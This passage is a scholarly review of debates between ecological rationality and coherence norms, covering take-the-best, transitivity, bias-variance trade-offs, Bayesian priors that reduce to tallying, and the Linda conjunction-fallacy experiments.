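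With yes/no cues, an average of 17% of the fitted rules for a data set had weights that met the strict condition, and in 32 of the 51 data sets the share was below 1%. Yet in the median data set, the first cue on which two objects differed gave the same answer as the whole linear rule in 96% of pairs with yes/no cues and 85% with the original numbers.

The two findings are compatible because the condition guards against the worst case, in which all the later cues point the other way, and few real pairs are like that. Often one object is at least as good as the other on every cue and better on at least one, so almost any sensible rule will pick it. With yes/no cues, such pairs and identical pairs together made up about half of all pairs on average.

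In many other pairs, one object's running total stays ahead as the cues are added in order of importance. Şimşek illustrates this with two piles of coins, one with 6 one-dollar coins, 4 fifty-cent coins and 2 ten-cent coins, and the other with 3, 5 and 1. The second pile has more fifty-cent coins, but the first must be worth more because its running totals of 6, 10 and 12 are higher than 3, 8 and 9. This looser condition, which includes the stricter one, covered 87% of pairs with yes/no cues and 58% with the original numbers.

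Şimşek tested no particular heuristic and does not read these figures as a success rate for take-the-best, and I would not either. The fitted linear rule supplied the order of the cues, and a person would have to find a good order some other way. The results also varied a lot. With the original numbers, deciding on the first cue reached 96% of the linear rule's accuracy in the median data set but only 51% in the worst. Arkes and colleagues cite the study for the claim that at least one favourable condition holds in 90% to 97% of comparisons, a range that fits the yes/no versions better than the original data.

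The agreement between take-the-best and a linear rule explains only why someone can skip most of the cues and lose so little accuracy. It does not show that take-the-best predicts better than the linear rule. Gigerenzer and Brighton argue for the separate claim that take-the-best often predicts better than regression.

### Which simple rules run in circles

The matching result makes it harder to use take-the-best as evidence against coherence. Linear rules are transitive, so take-the-best is also transitive where it gives the same answers.

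Take-the-best is always transitive if the order of the cues is fixed and every cue has a known yes/no value, except when it guesses at random between cities with identical values. Each city's values can be written as a string of ones and zeros, which take-the-best ranks much as a dictionary orders words. If A comes before B and B before C, then A comes before C. Adding up the cue values with weights of 1, ½, ¼ and so on produces the same choices, apart from the guesses, in any environment. Take-the-best is also transitive with numerical cues, provided that any difference on a cue, however small, decides the choice.

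Transitivity can fail when a person ignores small differences. For example, a person might compare the options x = (0,2), y = (1,1) and z = (2,0) by choosing the one with the higher first number if the gap is greater than 1, and otherwise the one with the higher second number. This person would choose x over y and y over z, but z over x.

| Comparison | Gap on the first number | What decides | Choice |
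|---|---|---|---|
| x and y | 1 | Second number, 2 against 1 | x |
| y and z | 1 | Second number, 1 against 0 | y |
| z and x | 2 | First number, 2 against 0 | z |

Suppose someone compares options on one attribute and turns to a second only when the difference on the first is small. She can then prefer x to y, y to z and z to x, because two differences she ignores can add up to one she does not. Mr S., the professor with circular preferences, fits this pattern exactly if the first attribute is salary, in steps of $500, and the second is academic rank. Ignoring small differences can be quite sensible, for instance when they are mostly measurement error, so a reasonable rule can produce the cycle that a money pump exploits.

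Cycles can also appear when the order of the cues varies. Gigerenzer and Goldstein tested a variant of take-the-best called Minimalist, in which a person picks cues at random. Suppose three cities have the cue profiles P = (1,0,0), Q = (0,1,0) and R = (0,0,1). If she draws the first cue for P and Q, the second for Q and R and the third for R and P, she will judge P larger than Q, Q larger than R and R larger than P.

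The remaining case involves missing knowledge. In an earlier version of take-the-best, from 1991, a person stopped only when one city had a definite yes and the other a definite no. Suppose she knows this much:

| Cue | P | Q | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | no | unknown |
| 2 | unknown | yes | no |
| 3 | no | no | yes |

P beats Q on the first cue, Q beats R on the second and R beats P on the third. If she then learns R's value on the first cue, the cycle disappears, whether that value is yes or no. Gigerenzer and Goldstein point out that such a learner could move from transitive judgments to circular ones and back as she picks up facts. In their 1996 version, the search also stops when one option has a yes and the other an unknown. Because this treats "unknown" like "no", the cycle cannot arise.

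Gigerenzer and Goldstein therefore say that take-the-best does not violate transitivity, while Minimalist does. Arkes and colleagues write more loosely that "lexicographic" rules, a family that includes take-the-best, can lead to systematic intransitivities. That is true of some of these rules, but not of take-the-best as defined in 1996.

City populations form an order, so any circle of judgments about them contains at least one mistake. These mistakes had little effect on accuracy in Gigerenzer and Goldstein's simulations, where Minimalist was on average only about one percentage point less accurate than take-the-best, but incoherence brought no benefit there either.

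A transitive rule can give wrong answers when the relation it describes is circular. Gigerenzer and Goldstein describe three species, A, B and C. A lives in water and on land, B in water and air, and C on land and in the air. A defeats B in water, B defeats C in the air, and C defeats A on land. Anyone who predicted the winners by giving each species a single strength score would get at least one of these contests wrong.

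The best-known heuristic in the programme mainly breaks two "classical" principles, that one should look up all the available information and that one should combine it. Neither is a coherence norm, so the heuristic is not an example of successful incoherence. A person can ignore most of the evidence and still have beliefs and choices that are consistent with one another.

### Four theses about coherence

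The direct challenge to coherence comes from Arkes and colleagues, who defend four theses:

- There is little evidence that incoherence is costly, or that people fail to learn to avoid it when it is.
- Rules that serve people or animals well can produce incoherent behaviour.
- Coherence is often out of reach, because checking for it takes too much computation or because goals conflict.
- Coherence is useful in particular environments, where it serves some other goal.

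The first thesis depends entirely on the record of actual losses. For the second, defenders of ecological rationality cite a foraging animal whose best choices form a cycle, a polite guest who leaves the last apple, and an experiment on logic by Gigerenzer and Klaus Hug. Participants in the experiment were given the rule that anyone who works at the weekend gets a day off during the week. They saw four cards, each representing an employee, with one side showing whether the employee had worked at the weekend and the other whether the employee had taken a day off. They had to choose the cards that could show someone breaking the rule.

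Seventy-five percent of those told to think like an employee chose "worked on the weekend" and "did not get a day off", the logically correct answer. Most of those told to think like an employer chose "did not work on the weekend" and "did get a day off", which only 2% of the first group did. Taken literally, the rule doesn't apply to people who didn't work, so neither card the employers chose could reveal a violation. Arkes and colleagues conclude that people were looking for cheats and not following logic. That seems right, but it doesn't establish that the employers were incoherent. They may have read the rule as a bargain in which a day off has to be earned, and they chose the correct cards for checking that bargain.

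The third thesis is right about belief systems of any size, but the example from Arkes and colleagues is weaker than they suggest. Someone with 20 beliefs about each of 150 acquaintances has 3,000 beliefs, which form 4,498,500 pairs. They say that checking one pair per second for eight hours a day would take over six years, but it would take about 156 days.

Checking beliefs in pairs is not enough, however. "Ann or Bob took the money", "Ann didn't take it" and "Bob didn't take it" cannot all be true, though any two of them can. One has to check all the beliefs together, and each added statement doubles the number of possible combinations of true and false. Arkes and colleagues also cite a proof that checking consistency in networks of probabilities is NP-hard, which means that no known method is fast in every case. This is a much better argument than the count of pairs, but one can still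 treat coherence as an ideal that people can only approach.

The argument about conflicting goals is the least convincing part of the case. Arkes and colleagues describe a doctor in Virginia, Merenstein, who explained the benefits and harms of a prostate cancer test to a patient. The man declined it and later died of the disease. His family sued, and the court held Merenstein's residency programme liable for $1 million. Merenstein then began recommending the test to every man, against his reading of the evidence. He was clearly torn between his patients' interests and his fear of lawsuits. But a person who cares about two things can still rank her options consistently, by deciding how much of one she would give up for the other. Utility theorists have studied this problem for decades.

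The fourth thesis is a concession that matters for interpreting the other three. Males of the fish *A. burtoni* fight over territory. Arkes and colleagues cite a 2007 study by Grosenick, Clement and Fernald as showing that a male can infer his rivals' ranks by watching them fight in pairs. If he sees A beat B and B beat C, he can treat A as stronger than C without seeing them meet. This lets him avoid dangerous fights he would lose. Arkes and colleagues add that once a fight has begun, it helps to be unpredictable.

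The fish benefits from transitive inference because his rivals can be ranked by strength. The same inference would mislead him among the three species that fight in water, air and on land, which can't be ranked this way. The example also concerns his beliefs about other fish, not his preferences. A fish who ranked all his rivals correctly could still prefer one food to a second, the second to a third, and the third to the first. The example therefore supports transitive reasoning about things that have an order, but it doesn't show that preferences should be transitive, as the money-pump argument was meant to.

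Arkes and colleagues also give an example from the courts. In a study by Lindsey, Hertwig and Gigerenzer, 27 legal professionals and 127 advanced law students read realistic rape cases that depended on a DNA match. When the DNA evidence was given as conditional probabilities, 45% of the professionals found the defendant guilty. When the same evidence was given as counts, such as how many people in every 100,000 would match without being the source, 32% did. Among the students, the share fell from 55% to 33%. If different courts use different formats, similar defendants will get different verdicts. Arkes and colleagues stress that consistency is valuable here because it serves people's right to equal treatment.

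### Norms from experiments

Arkes and colleagues also want to change how psychologists study rationality. They say researchers usually take a rule from logic or probability, put it in a story, and blame the mind when people's answers depart from the rule. Their own four-step method starts from the person's goal. For someone choosing between two investment plans, the goal might be to predict which will earn more. The researcher could then compare take-the-best with a linear rule in environments with structures like those in Şimşek's data.

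The resulting recommendation holds only for one goal, one kind of environment and the strategies that researchers compared. Gigerenzer and Sturm (2012) accept these limits in *How (far) can rationality be naturalized?* In their view, such research shows which of the tested strategies is better but does not identify the best possible one.

Gigerenzer and Sturm also say that in some domains their arguments do not challenge the standard view of rationality, which is based on logic and probability. Their position is more modest than that of Arkes and colleagues, who close by writing that a smart choice has "surprisingly little to do" with coherence. Someone who agrees with Gigerenzer and Sturm can use take-the-best to guess which of two cities is larger and still think it a mistake to conclude that city A is larger than B, B is larger than C, and C is larger than A.

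## Whether heuristics win by ignoring information

Gigerenzer's group argues that people sometimes predict better when they ignore information, even if getting and using it would take no effort or money. They call this a less-is-more effect. The effect matters for coherence norms because someone who reasons by the laws of probability has no reason to ignore such information. If ignoring it improves predictions, those laws look like a poor guide.

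### The contest on 20 data sets

In the 1970s, Robyn Dawes and others found that a linear rule with equal weights predicted almost as accurately as multiple regression, and sometimes more accurately. Regression calculates the weights that best fit the data, so the result seemed absurd. Gigerenzer and Brighton report that distinguished colleagues told Dawes his results were impossible. The comparison was slightly uneven because the researchers tested regression, but not the equal-weight rule, on new cases.

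In 1999, Jean Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Daniel Goldstein ran a fairer contest and entered take-the-best. They used 20 data sets, ten of them from a textbook on regression, with 11 to 395 objects and 3 to 18 cues each. A typical task was to say which of two Chicago high schools had the higher dropout rate, or which of two houses sold for more. They tested every method by cross-validation, which means fitting it to one part of the data and scoring its predictions on the rest. Todd and Gigerenzer (2000) give the averages:

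| Method | Cues used | Correct when fitting | Correct when predicting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take-the-best | 2.4 | 75% | 71% |
| Tallying (count the cues for each option) | 7.7 | 73% | 69% |
| Multiple regression | 7.7 | 77% | 68% |
| Minimalist (cues in random order) | 2.2 | 69% | 65% |

Regression did best on the data it was fitted to, and take-the-best did best on new data. Gigerenzer and Brighton had asked audiences of decision theorists to predict the result. The experienced ones consistently expected take-the-best to score 5 to 10 percentage points below regression, and nobody expected it to do better.

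In the table, minimalist used the fewest cues and predicted worst, while tallying used all of them and still predicted slightly better than regression, so the results do not show that fewer cues are better. Tallying ignores how much each cue matters, while take-the-best ignores the later cues and any overlap between cues, such as the tendency of big houses to have both more bedrooms and more bathrooms. Explaining the result requires showing why using these particular kinds of information made predictions worse.

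Regression is also a fairly weak benchmark. In 2003, Nick Chater and colleagues tested take-the-best against a neural network, a program that builds decision trees, and two models that compare new cases with remembered ones. The task was again to pick the larger of two German cities. Take-the-best matched or beat the other methods when the training set contained up to 40% of the cities, and did worse when it contained more. But Chater and colleagues scored the methods on all the cities, including those in the training set, which favours a method that memorises. When Henry Brighton repeated the test in 2006, he scored the methods only on cities outside the training set, and take-the-best did better than the others at every sample size. He found much the same in most of the 20 data sets.

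### Bias, variance and noise

Gigerenzer and Brighton explain these results with a standard piece of statistics. Imagine drawing many samples of the same size from one environment and fitting a model to each. The bias is the gap between the average of the fitted models and the truth. The variance is how widely the fitted models scatter around their own average. Noise is the part of the outcome that no model could predict. The expected squared error is then

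total error = bias² + variance + noise.

Suppose the true value of something is 10. One method always estimates 12, so it has a bias of 2, no variance and a squared error of 4. Another estimates 7 from half the samples and 13 from the other half. It is right on average, but its squared error is 9.

Gigerenzer and Brighton illustrate the trade-off with London's daily temperatures in 2000. They fitted curves of varying flexibility to random samples of 30 days. More flexible curves fitted the samples better, but a fairly simple curve (a polynomial of degree 4) best predicted the other days. They then invented a place whose true temperatures followed a curve of degree 3, so that they could measure bias and variance separately. A curve of degree 2 cannot match that pattern, however much data one has. It still predicted better than a curve of degree 10, which can match the pattern but also fits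 the random variation in each sample.

Brighton and Gigerenzer (2015), in *The bias bias*, give the example of retailers predicting which past customers will buy again. Markus Wübben and Florian von Wangenheim compared an elaborate probability model with the rule that a customer who has bought nothing for some fixed period, such as nine months, is gone. They fitted the model to 40 weeks of sales and tested both methods on the next 40. The rule was right for 83% of clothing customers, against 75% for the model, and for 77% of airline customers, against 74%. Both were right for 77% of music customers. Experienced managers had supplied the cut-off period, so almost nothing had to be estimated from the sample and the rule's variance was very low. The rule still used information, because the cut-off drew on what the managers already knew.

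When take-the-best predicts better than its rivals, the reason must be lower variance rather than lower bias, because practically every rival can reproduce any pattern of answers that it can. To find the source of the lower variance, Gigerenzer and Brighton compared take-the-best with a "greedy" version that takes the overlap between cues into account. After choosing the most valid cue, the greedy version recalculates the validity of the remaining cues, using only the pairs that the chosen cue left undecided. It always fits known data at least as well as take-the-best, but it did worse on new German cities, about as badly as the neural network and the decision trees. Estimating the overlap from a few cases adds more error through variance than it removes.

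This does not happen in every environment. In an artificial environment where the cues were uncorrelated and their validities fell steeply, take-the-best had no bias, but the greedy version predicted better because it had lower variance. In another, where every cue was as strongly correlated with the answer as possible, take-the-best predicted better. So the condition on weights under which take-the-best agrees with a linear rule does not identify the environments where it learns best from a small sample.

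### Tallying as a limit of Bayesian inference

Parpart, Jones and Love, in *Heuristics as Bayesian inference under extreme priors* (2018), argue that a heuristic's success against regression proves much less than it seems to. Someone who uses ordinary regression acts as if she knew nothing beforehand about how large the weights might be. A Bayesian starts with a prior, a probability distribution over the possible weights, and updates it on the data by Bayes' rule. Parpart and colleagues prove that their Bayesian model, "half-ridge", turns into tallying as the prior becomes infinitely strong.

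1. Code each training pair. A cue counts as +1 if it favours the left-hand option, −1 if it favours the right-hand one and 0 if the options tie. The outcome y is +1 or −1, depending on which option really had the higher value.
2. Ordinary regression finds the weights w that minimise the squared error ‖y − Xw‖², where X is the table of coded cues.
3. Ridge regression adds a penalty for large weights and minimises ‖y − Xw‖² + θ‖w‖². A larger θ pulls all the weights closer to zero.
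4. This penalty is equivalent to a bell-shaped prior on each weight, centred on zero with variance η², where θ = σ²/η² and σ² is the variance of the noise. A small η means the person is very sure that every weight is close to zero.
5. Assume that she knows which way each cue points, for example that more bedrooms never lower the price of a house. Cut off the half of each bell curve that has the wrong sign.
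6. Let η shrink towards zero. All the weights shrink with it, but only their relative sizes affect a choice, so divide each one by η. For every cue that points in the positive direction, the expected value then approaches the same number, whatever the training data:

E[wᵢ / η] → √(2/π) ≈ 0.80.

Giving every cue equal weight is tallying. A person this sure that all the weights are tiny learns nothing from the data about which is larger, and so uses only the direction of each cue. If η instead grows without limit, the prior no longer affects the size of the weights, and the result is regression with their signs fixed in advance.

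A small example shows what happens between the extremes. Suppose a strong cue alone decided 10 training pairs and was right in 9. Two weak cues each decided another 10 pairs alone and were right in 6. With a noise variance of 1, the half-ridge model gives these expected weights:

| Strength of the prior (1/η²) | Strong cue | Each weak cue | If the strong cue opposes both weak ones |
|---|---|---|---|
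| 0 | 0.81 | 0.34 | Follow the strong cue |
| 90 | 0.117 | 0.088 | Follow the weak cues |
| 9,990 | 0.0083 | 0.0081 | Follow the weak cues |

At a strength of 90, the person still gives the strong cue a third more weight than either weak cue, and at 9,990 she is almost tallying, giving all three cues nearly equal weight.

Parpart and colleagues use another model for take-the-best. They copy the outcome once for each cue and predict every copy from all the cues. The prior penalises only the weights linking a copy to cues other than its own. When the prior is infinitely strong, each cue predicts only its own copy, with a weight of 2v − 1, where v is the cue's validity. For example, a cue with a validity of 0.87 gets a weight of 0.74. They then use the largest of these predictions to decide, which gives the same choices as take-the-best.

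This result is weaker than the one for tallying. Parpart and colleagues showed that tallying is a limiting case of ordinary Bayesian inference, but take-the-best is a limiting case only if one adds their rule of following the largest prediction, which the prior does not imply. They also admit that the model for take-the-best is misspecified, since there is really only one outcome to predict.

### Priors of intermediate strength

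Parpart and colleagues ran the half-ridge model on the 20 data sets of the 1999 contest, with 21 prior strengths and training sets of 10, 20 or 115 pairs. In every data set and at every training size, a prior of intermediate strength predicted best, beating both tallying and regression with the signs fixed. People who used such a prior would ignore no information, but they would give a small sample less weight than regression does.

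Fixing the signs also changed the result at the extremes, with regression now beating tallying. In the 1999 contest, regression had to learn each cue's direction from the sample, and it sometimes got this wrong. When Parpart and colleagues made the methods learn the directions, the less-is-more effects returned. With 10 or 20 training pairs, take-the-best beat ordinary regression in 18 of the 20 data sets and tallying beat it in 11. Priors of intermediate strength still generally did best.

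Sample size also matters. One data set has 22 houses, which form 231 pairs, and 10 cues. Take-the-best was better than regression at predicting which house in a pair had sold for more when both were trained on 20 pairs, but worse when they were trained on 100. This is expected from the decomposition of error, since variance shrinks as data accumulate but bias does not.

However, Parpart and colleagues showed that a better prior exists in each of these environments, not that a person there would have found it. In their simulations, they tried every strength of prior and saw afterwards which predicted best. Someone facing a new problem has to choose a strength beforehand or estimate it from the same small sample, and that estimate has its own variance. This may not weaken the case against heuristics much, because within each data set the best strength stayed roughly the same from 10 pairs to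 115.

### Where the prior comes from

I know of no direct reply from Gigerenzer's group to this proof, but their general position implies one. In *Classification in the Wild* (2020), Katsikopoulos, Şimşek, Buckmann and Gigerenzer argue that outside the laboratory the future is unknowable, and that nobody can meaningfully reduce uncertainty to probability. A Bayesian strikes the best balance between prior and data only if her model of the situation is correct. In a large world she cannot list all the possibilities, so she cannot know that her model is correct.

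Heuristics also depend on prior knowledge. Tallying requires knowing which way each cue points, and the rule for lost customers required a sensible cut-off. But this knowledge is coarser and easier to get. Most people know that an extra bedroom raises the price of a house, but few could say how confident they are that a bedroom and a garage matter about equally. The ecological side can reasonably claim that people often have only rough knowledge.

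Forecasts of influenza illustrate both positions. In *Transparent modeling of influenza incidence*, Katsikopoulos, Şimşek and colleagues (2022) compare forecasting from big data with forecasting from a single data point. The single-point heuristic is to predict that next week's flu-related visits to the doctor will equal the latest figure. This is sensible if conditions change so quickly that older figures mislead. A Bayesian who believed that the number of visits moves up or down at random from week to week would make the same forecast and also treat the older figures as irrelevant. Unlike someone using the heuristic, however, she needs a model of how flu behaves.

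Heuristics have also done well against methods more powerful than regression. Katsikopoulos (2024), in *Human and Artificial Decision Making*, reports a comparison on 64 classification tasks, the largest with 32,561 cases. Tallying and very short decision trees were each half a percentage point behind CART, a standard program for growing full-sized trees. CART did better on easy tasks and the heuristics did better on hard ones. *Decision Heuristics for Comparison* (2017) compares heuristics with methods such as random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees. Across 56 data sets, the heuristics were on average a few percentage points behind the best method, and on many of them they were the most accurate for at least some training set sizes.

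These are good results for such simple rules, but they are mostly evidence that heuristics come close to methods that use more information. They are also weak evidence about large worlds, because in cross-validation the new cases come from the same table as the old ones, so nothing unforeseen can happen. The customer study was a harder test because it used one period to predict the next.

### Simple models and very large ones

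Some of the most successful models in use are neural networks with more adjustable parameters than data points. This is puzzling if ignoring information helps by reducing variance, because such flexible models should then predict badly from limited data. Dubova, Chandramouli and colleagues (2025), including Gigerenzer, take up this puzzle in *Is Ockham's razor losing its edge?* and conclude that simplicity improves predictions when the simplifying assumptions are reliable and harms them when the assumptions are wrong. In predicting whether offenders will reoffend, for example, they find little evidence that complex models do better than ones with a few important variables. But psychologists who leave out where, when and on whom they ran a study may omit the factors that drive the result.

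Dubova and colleagues give an example in which curves are fitted to data from a polynomial of degree 3. Curves of degree 3 and degree 1,000 both predict well, while curves of degree 1 and degree 20 do not. Beyond degree 3, prediction error rises and then falls again as parameters are added, a pattern known as double descent. Countless curves of degree 1,000 can pass through a small set of points, and common fitting procedures seem to favour smooth ones. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) makes a similar argument about neural networks. It is still unclear how well such models predict in entirely new settings.

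Double descent is consistent with the decomposition of error, because variance falls again in these very large models. It is also compatible with the position of Brighton and Gigerenzer, who had already warned against measuring a model's complexity by counting its parameters. But it weakens the variance-based argument for simple rules, because a person can keep variance low by looking at one cue, but an engineer can also do so with a huge network and a fitting procedure that favours smooth answers. Both methods predict well only if their built-in preferences suit the environment.

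Bayesian inference also favours simplicity, as a consequence of the laws of probability. Suppose a narrow explanation allows 10 outcomes and a flexible one allows those 10 and 90 others, with each explanation treating its outcomes as equally likely. If one of the 10 occurs, it was ten times as likely under the narrow explanation, so Bayes' rule multiplies the odds in favour of that explanation by ten. One can therefore value simplicity for its effect on prediction without giving up any coherence norm. Piasini, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Occam's razor guides human decision-making*, found that people's preferences between explanations match theories of this kind. Their participants kept preferring the simpler explanation even when doing so hurt their performance.

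### Two attempts to join the camps

Resource-rational analysis, which Thomas Griffiths, Falk Lieder and Noah Goodman described in 2015, keeps the idea of maximising expected utility but applies it to ways of thinking. The best decision procedure h is the one with the highest value of

E[u(h)] − E[cost(h)],

where u(h) is the utility of the decisions it leads to and cost(h) is the time and effort of using it. Suppose a right answer is worth $1 and each cue costs some money to look up. Take-the-best earns 71 cents on average, less the price of 2.4 cues. Imagine a well-tuned Bayesian method that is right 73% of the time but needs all 7.7 cues. Take-the-best is then the better choice if a cue costs more than about 0.4 cents, and the Bayesian method is better if cues are cheaper.

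Gigerenzer and Brighton object to theories that treat thinking as optimisation under constraints, because these theories assume that more information would always be better if it were free. In the 1999 contest, take-the-best beat regression at every cue price, including zero, where regression earned 68 cents. Their objection is fair against anyone who assumes that accuracy always rises with effort, but not against the resource-rational formula, which allows for a procedure that is more accurate and also takes less effort. The harder problem for resource-rational analysis is that somebody has to know how well each procedure will do on average, and in a large world that knowledge may not be available.

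Jagadish, Thalmann and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-learning ecological priors from large language models explains human learning*, try to get the missing knowledge from the environment with a method called ecologically rational meta-learned inference (ERMI). They first used a large language model to generate thousands of realistic prediction problems, such as predicting a person's weight from calories eaten, and fill in plausible numbers. The generated problems had statistical properties similar to those of the real data sets available for comparison. They then trained a neural network on many of these problems, without giving it a heuristic or an explicit prior, so that it learned to solve new problems of this kind from a few examples. Networks trained this way come close to the best possible Bayesian inference for the problems they were trained on.

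For choices between two options, Jagadish and colleagues trained three such networks, each on about 7,000 problems. They measured how unevenly each network weighted the cues, on a scale where 0 means equal weights and higher values mean that fewer cues dominate.

| What the training problems had in common | Unevenness of weights | Strategy it resembles |
|---|---|---|
| Cues ranked by importance | 0.34 | Deciding on one cue |
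| All cues pointing in a known direction | 0.07 | Tallying |
| Neither | 0.18 | Weighing and adding |

Earlier experiments by Marcel Binz and colleagues found that people used the same strategies in the matching conditions. The result for known directions is also consistent with the half-ridge proof, in which someone who knows little beyond the direction of each cue ends up tallying. In two experiments where participants had no such hints, ERMI best described an estimated 73% of participants in one and 63% in the other, ahead of models that always used one cue or always weighted cues equally.

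ERMI leaves out limits on memory and attention, and most of the evidence for it concerns how closely it matches people's choices, not how good those choices are. But the networks approximate Bayesian inference and still end up close to the heuristics when their training problems have the right structure. This makes it hard to treat ecological rationality and coherent inference as rivals. In such an environment, someone who reasons coherently from a good prior and someone who uses the right heuristic will mostly make the same choices.

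Gigerenzer's group is right that heuristics succeed by fitting their environment, if "environment" includes how much data a person has. The Bayesian reply refutes the group's further claim that coherent inference could not do as well. The 1999 contest never tested that claim, because regression with no prior knowledge is a poor stand-in for coherent inference, and take-the-best breaks no coherence norm in these comparisons. But a person with little data and no trustworthy prior may still predict better with a simple rule than with the Bayesian model she would actually build.

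## The Linda problem and the question of which norm applies

Take-the-best ignores evidence without breaking a coherence norm. The Linda problem looks like a clearer case of incoherence, because most people who answer it seem to break the conjunction rule. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, told students about a woman named Linda, who is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She studied philosophy, cared deeply about discrimination and social justice, and took part in anti-nuclear demonstrations. They then asked which of two statements was more probable:

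- Linda is a bank teller.
- Linda is a bank teller and is active in the feminist movement.

Of 142 undergraduates, 85% judged it more probable that Linda is a feminist bank teller than that she is a bank teller. But every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, so the first statement cannot be more probable than the second.

Tversky and Kahneman attributed the result to representativeness, the tendency to judge how probable something is by how well it matches a stereotype. Linda doesn't sound like a bank teller, but she sounds a little more like a feminist bank teller. Students who ranked a list of statements by how closely Linda resembled the typical member of each group gave almost the same order as other students who ranked them by probability. When the researchers described Linda only as a "31-year-old woman", almost everyone obeyed the conjunction rule.

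Some students might have taken "Linda is a bank teller" to mean that she is a bank teller and not a feminist. On that reading their answer breaks no rule. Tversky and Kahneman therefore tried other versions:

| Task | Who answered | Broke the conjunction rule |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the more probable statement | Undergraduates | 85% |
| Rate the probability of each statement from 1 to 9 | Undergraduates | 82% |
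| The same, with "whether or not she is active in the feminist movement" added to the bank-teller statement | Undergraduates | 57% |
| Choose which statement to bet on, for an imaginary $10 | Undergraduates | 56% |
| Rate the probability of each statement from 1 to 9 | Graduate students with several statistics courses | 36% |

Practising physicians made the same kind of error about patients' symptoms, in 91% of cases on average. Of the 62 asked how they had read the symptoms, 60 said they had taken each one to be among several, not the only one the patient had, which rules out the misreading for those 60. When the researchers showed another group of physicians their own errors, most seemed surprised and dismayed. Their reaction matters because Tversky and Kahneman call an answer a fallacy only if most people who give it would agree, after an explanation, that they had made a real mistake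 and should have known better.

### What "probable" means

Gigerenzer and his colleagues object that the students may have been answering a different question. Hertwig and Gigerenzer (1999), in *The 'Conjunction Fallacy' Revisited*, start from the philosopher Paul Grice's observation that listeners expect what a speaker tells them to be relevant. Someone who applies the conjunction rule can answer without reading the description of Linda. Students who assume that the description is relevant will therefore look for a meaning of "probable" that makes it matter, such as "plausible" or "supported by the evidence", both of which appear in dictionaries. In either sense, "feminist bank teller" may well be the better answer.

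To test this, Hertwig and Gigerenzer gave the problem to 18 students in Munich, 15 of whom broke the conjunction rule. They then asked the students to explain the word "probability" to an imaginary participant who spoke little German. Only 7 of the 39 explanations were mathematical, and 12 of the 15 students who had broken the rule gave no mathematical explanation. The sample is small, and the students explained the word after answering the problem, so some may have been describing what they had just done. Still, the results make it doubtful that everyone understood the question as the experimenters did.

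The word "probable" cannot be the whole explanation, because the error survives without it. In another of Tversky and Kahneman's experiments, students chose a sequence of colours and won $25 if it turned up in 20 rolls of a die with four green faces and two red ones. The question contained neither "probable" nor "and". One option was red, green, red, red, red, and another was the same sequence with an extra green in front. Whenever the longer sequence turns up, the shorter one does too, so the shorter one is always at least as good a bet. Yet 65% of the 125 students who played for real money chose the longer one, which has a higher share of green. Gigerenzer (1996), in *On Narrow Norms and Vague Heuristics*, answers that Klaus Fiedler largely removed this error too, by asking for frequencies. But preventing the error this way doesn't show that the students who bet on the longer sequence had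 misunderstood anything.

The argument from language also supports ecological rationality less than it may seem to. If students took "probable" to mean "plausible", they broke no law of probability, so their answers do not show that people can reason well while being incoherent. Their answers also give no reason to reject the conjunction rule. To challenge the rule itself, Gigerenzer needs his separate argument about single events.

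### Asking for frequencies

Researchers can avoid the word "probable" by asking how many of 100 women like Linda are bank tellers, and how many are bank tellers and active in the feminist movement. *How to Make Cognitive Illusions Disappear* (Gigerenzer, 1991) reports that this wording cut violations of the conjunction rule from 91% to 22% and from 83% to 17% in Fiedler's two experiments.

Kahneman and Tversky replied in 1996 that they had discovered this effect themselves. In their 1983 paper, students estimated what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one. When estimating percentages, 65% of students gave the higher figure to the second group, compared with 25% when estimating numbers of men. This fell to 11% among students who also estimated how many of the men were over 55 before estimating how many were over 55 and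 had had a heart attack. Gigerenzer grants that they were the first to show the effect for the conjunction rule, but adds that he had always cited them for it and that they never mentioned the result in their own four pages of discussion.

Kahneman and Tversky think the effect occurs because counting people makes it easy to see that one group lies inside the other. Hertwig and Gigerenzer think it occurs because "how many" has fewer possible meanings than "how probable".

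Kahneman and Tversky also reported that the effect depends on seeing both questions. They asked two groups, of 33 and 31 students, for frequencies among women like Linda. One group estimated how many were bank tellers and the other how many were feminist bank tellers. The average estimate was higher for feminist bank tellers. Gigerenzer replies that this is not incoherent, because no student gave both estimates.

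He is right that no student stated a contradiction. But random assignment should make the two groups similar, so if every student had a settled answer to both questions, some must have had a higher number in mind for feminist bank tellers than for bank tellers. They may not have had settled answers, though. People may make up such numbers on the spot, in which case the conflict is between two answers that nobody holds at the same time. It is open to question whether a coherence norm covers such a case. Outside the laboratory, however, people often meet related questions days apart, so a norm that covered only answers given side by side would hardly apply to most of what they believe.

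### A joint experiment

Ralph Hertwig, Gigerenzer's colleague, suspected that the separate groups had misread "bank tellers and active feminists". In ordinary speech "and" can add two groups together, as in "we invited friends and colleagues". He repeated the study in Munich, asking students to estimate how many of 1,000 women like Linda fit a description. The average estimates were 132 for bank tellers, 337 for "bank tellers and active feminists", but only 125 for "bank tellers who are active in the feminist movement". Nearly a third of those who saw the version with "and" asked the experimenter what it meant.

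Kahneman disagreed with this explanation, and the two agreed to settle the matter together, with Barbara Mellers as arbiter. Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman (2001), in *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?*, report three experiments in which separate groups estimated how many of 100 people like Linda fitted one description. Hertwig predicted that the wording "and are" would remove the effect, and Kahneman predicted that it would not. In some experiments the students also estimated the size of unrelated groups, such as high school teachers. These are the average estimates:

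| Description | One unrelated group | No unrelated groups | Five unrelated groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank tellers | 24.6 | 21.4 | 14.3 |
| Bank tellers and feminists | 39.9 | 30.4 | 26.4 |
| Bank tellers and are feminists | 40.2 | 21.8 | 22.8 |
| Bank tellers who are feminists | 34.6 | 23.1 | Not tested |

The wording "and are" produced as large a conjunction effect as "and" when there were one or five unrelated groups. The effect disappeared for both of Hertwig's wordings when there were none. Nobody had predicted this pattern, and Kahneman called the middle column a complete surprise.

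Both men changed their views a little. Hertwig accepted that the ambiguity of "and" was only one cause. The first experiment supported this, because people also gave a significantly higher estimate for "feminist bank tellers", which contains no "and", than for "bank tellers". Kahneman accepted that people sometimes set the stereotype aside, and suggested that they read a description more carefully when they have nothing to compare it with. Hertwig pointed out that adding five groups had lowered the estimate for bank tellers and left the estimate for "and are" almost unchanged, so an experimenter can make the effect appear or disappear by choosing what else to ask about.

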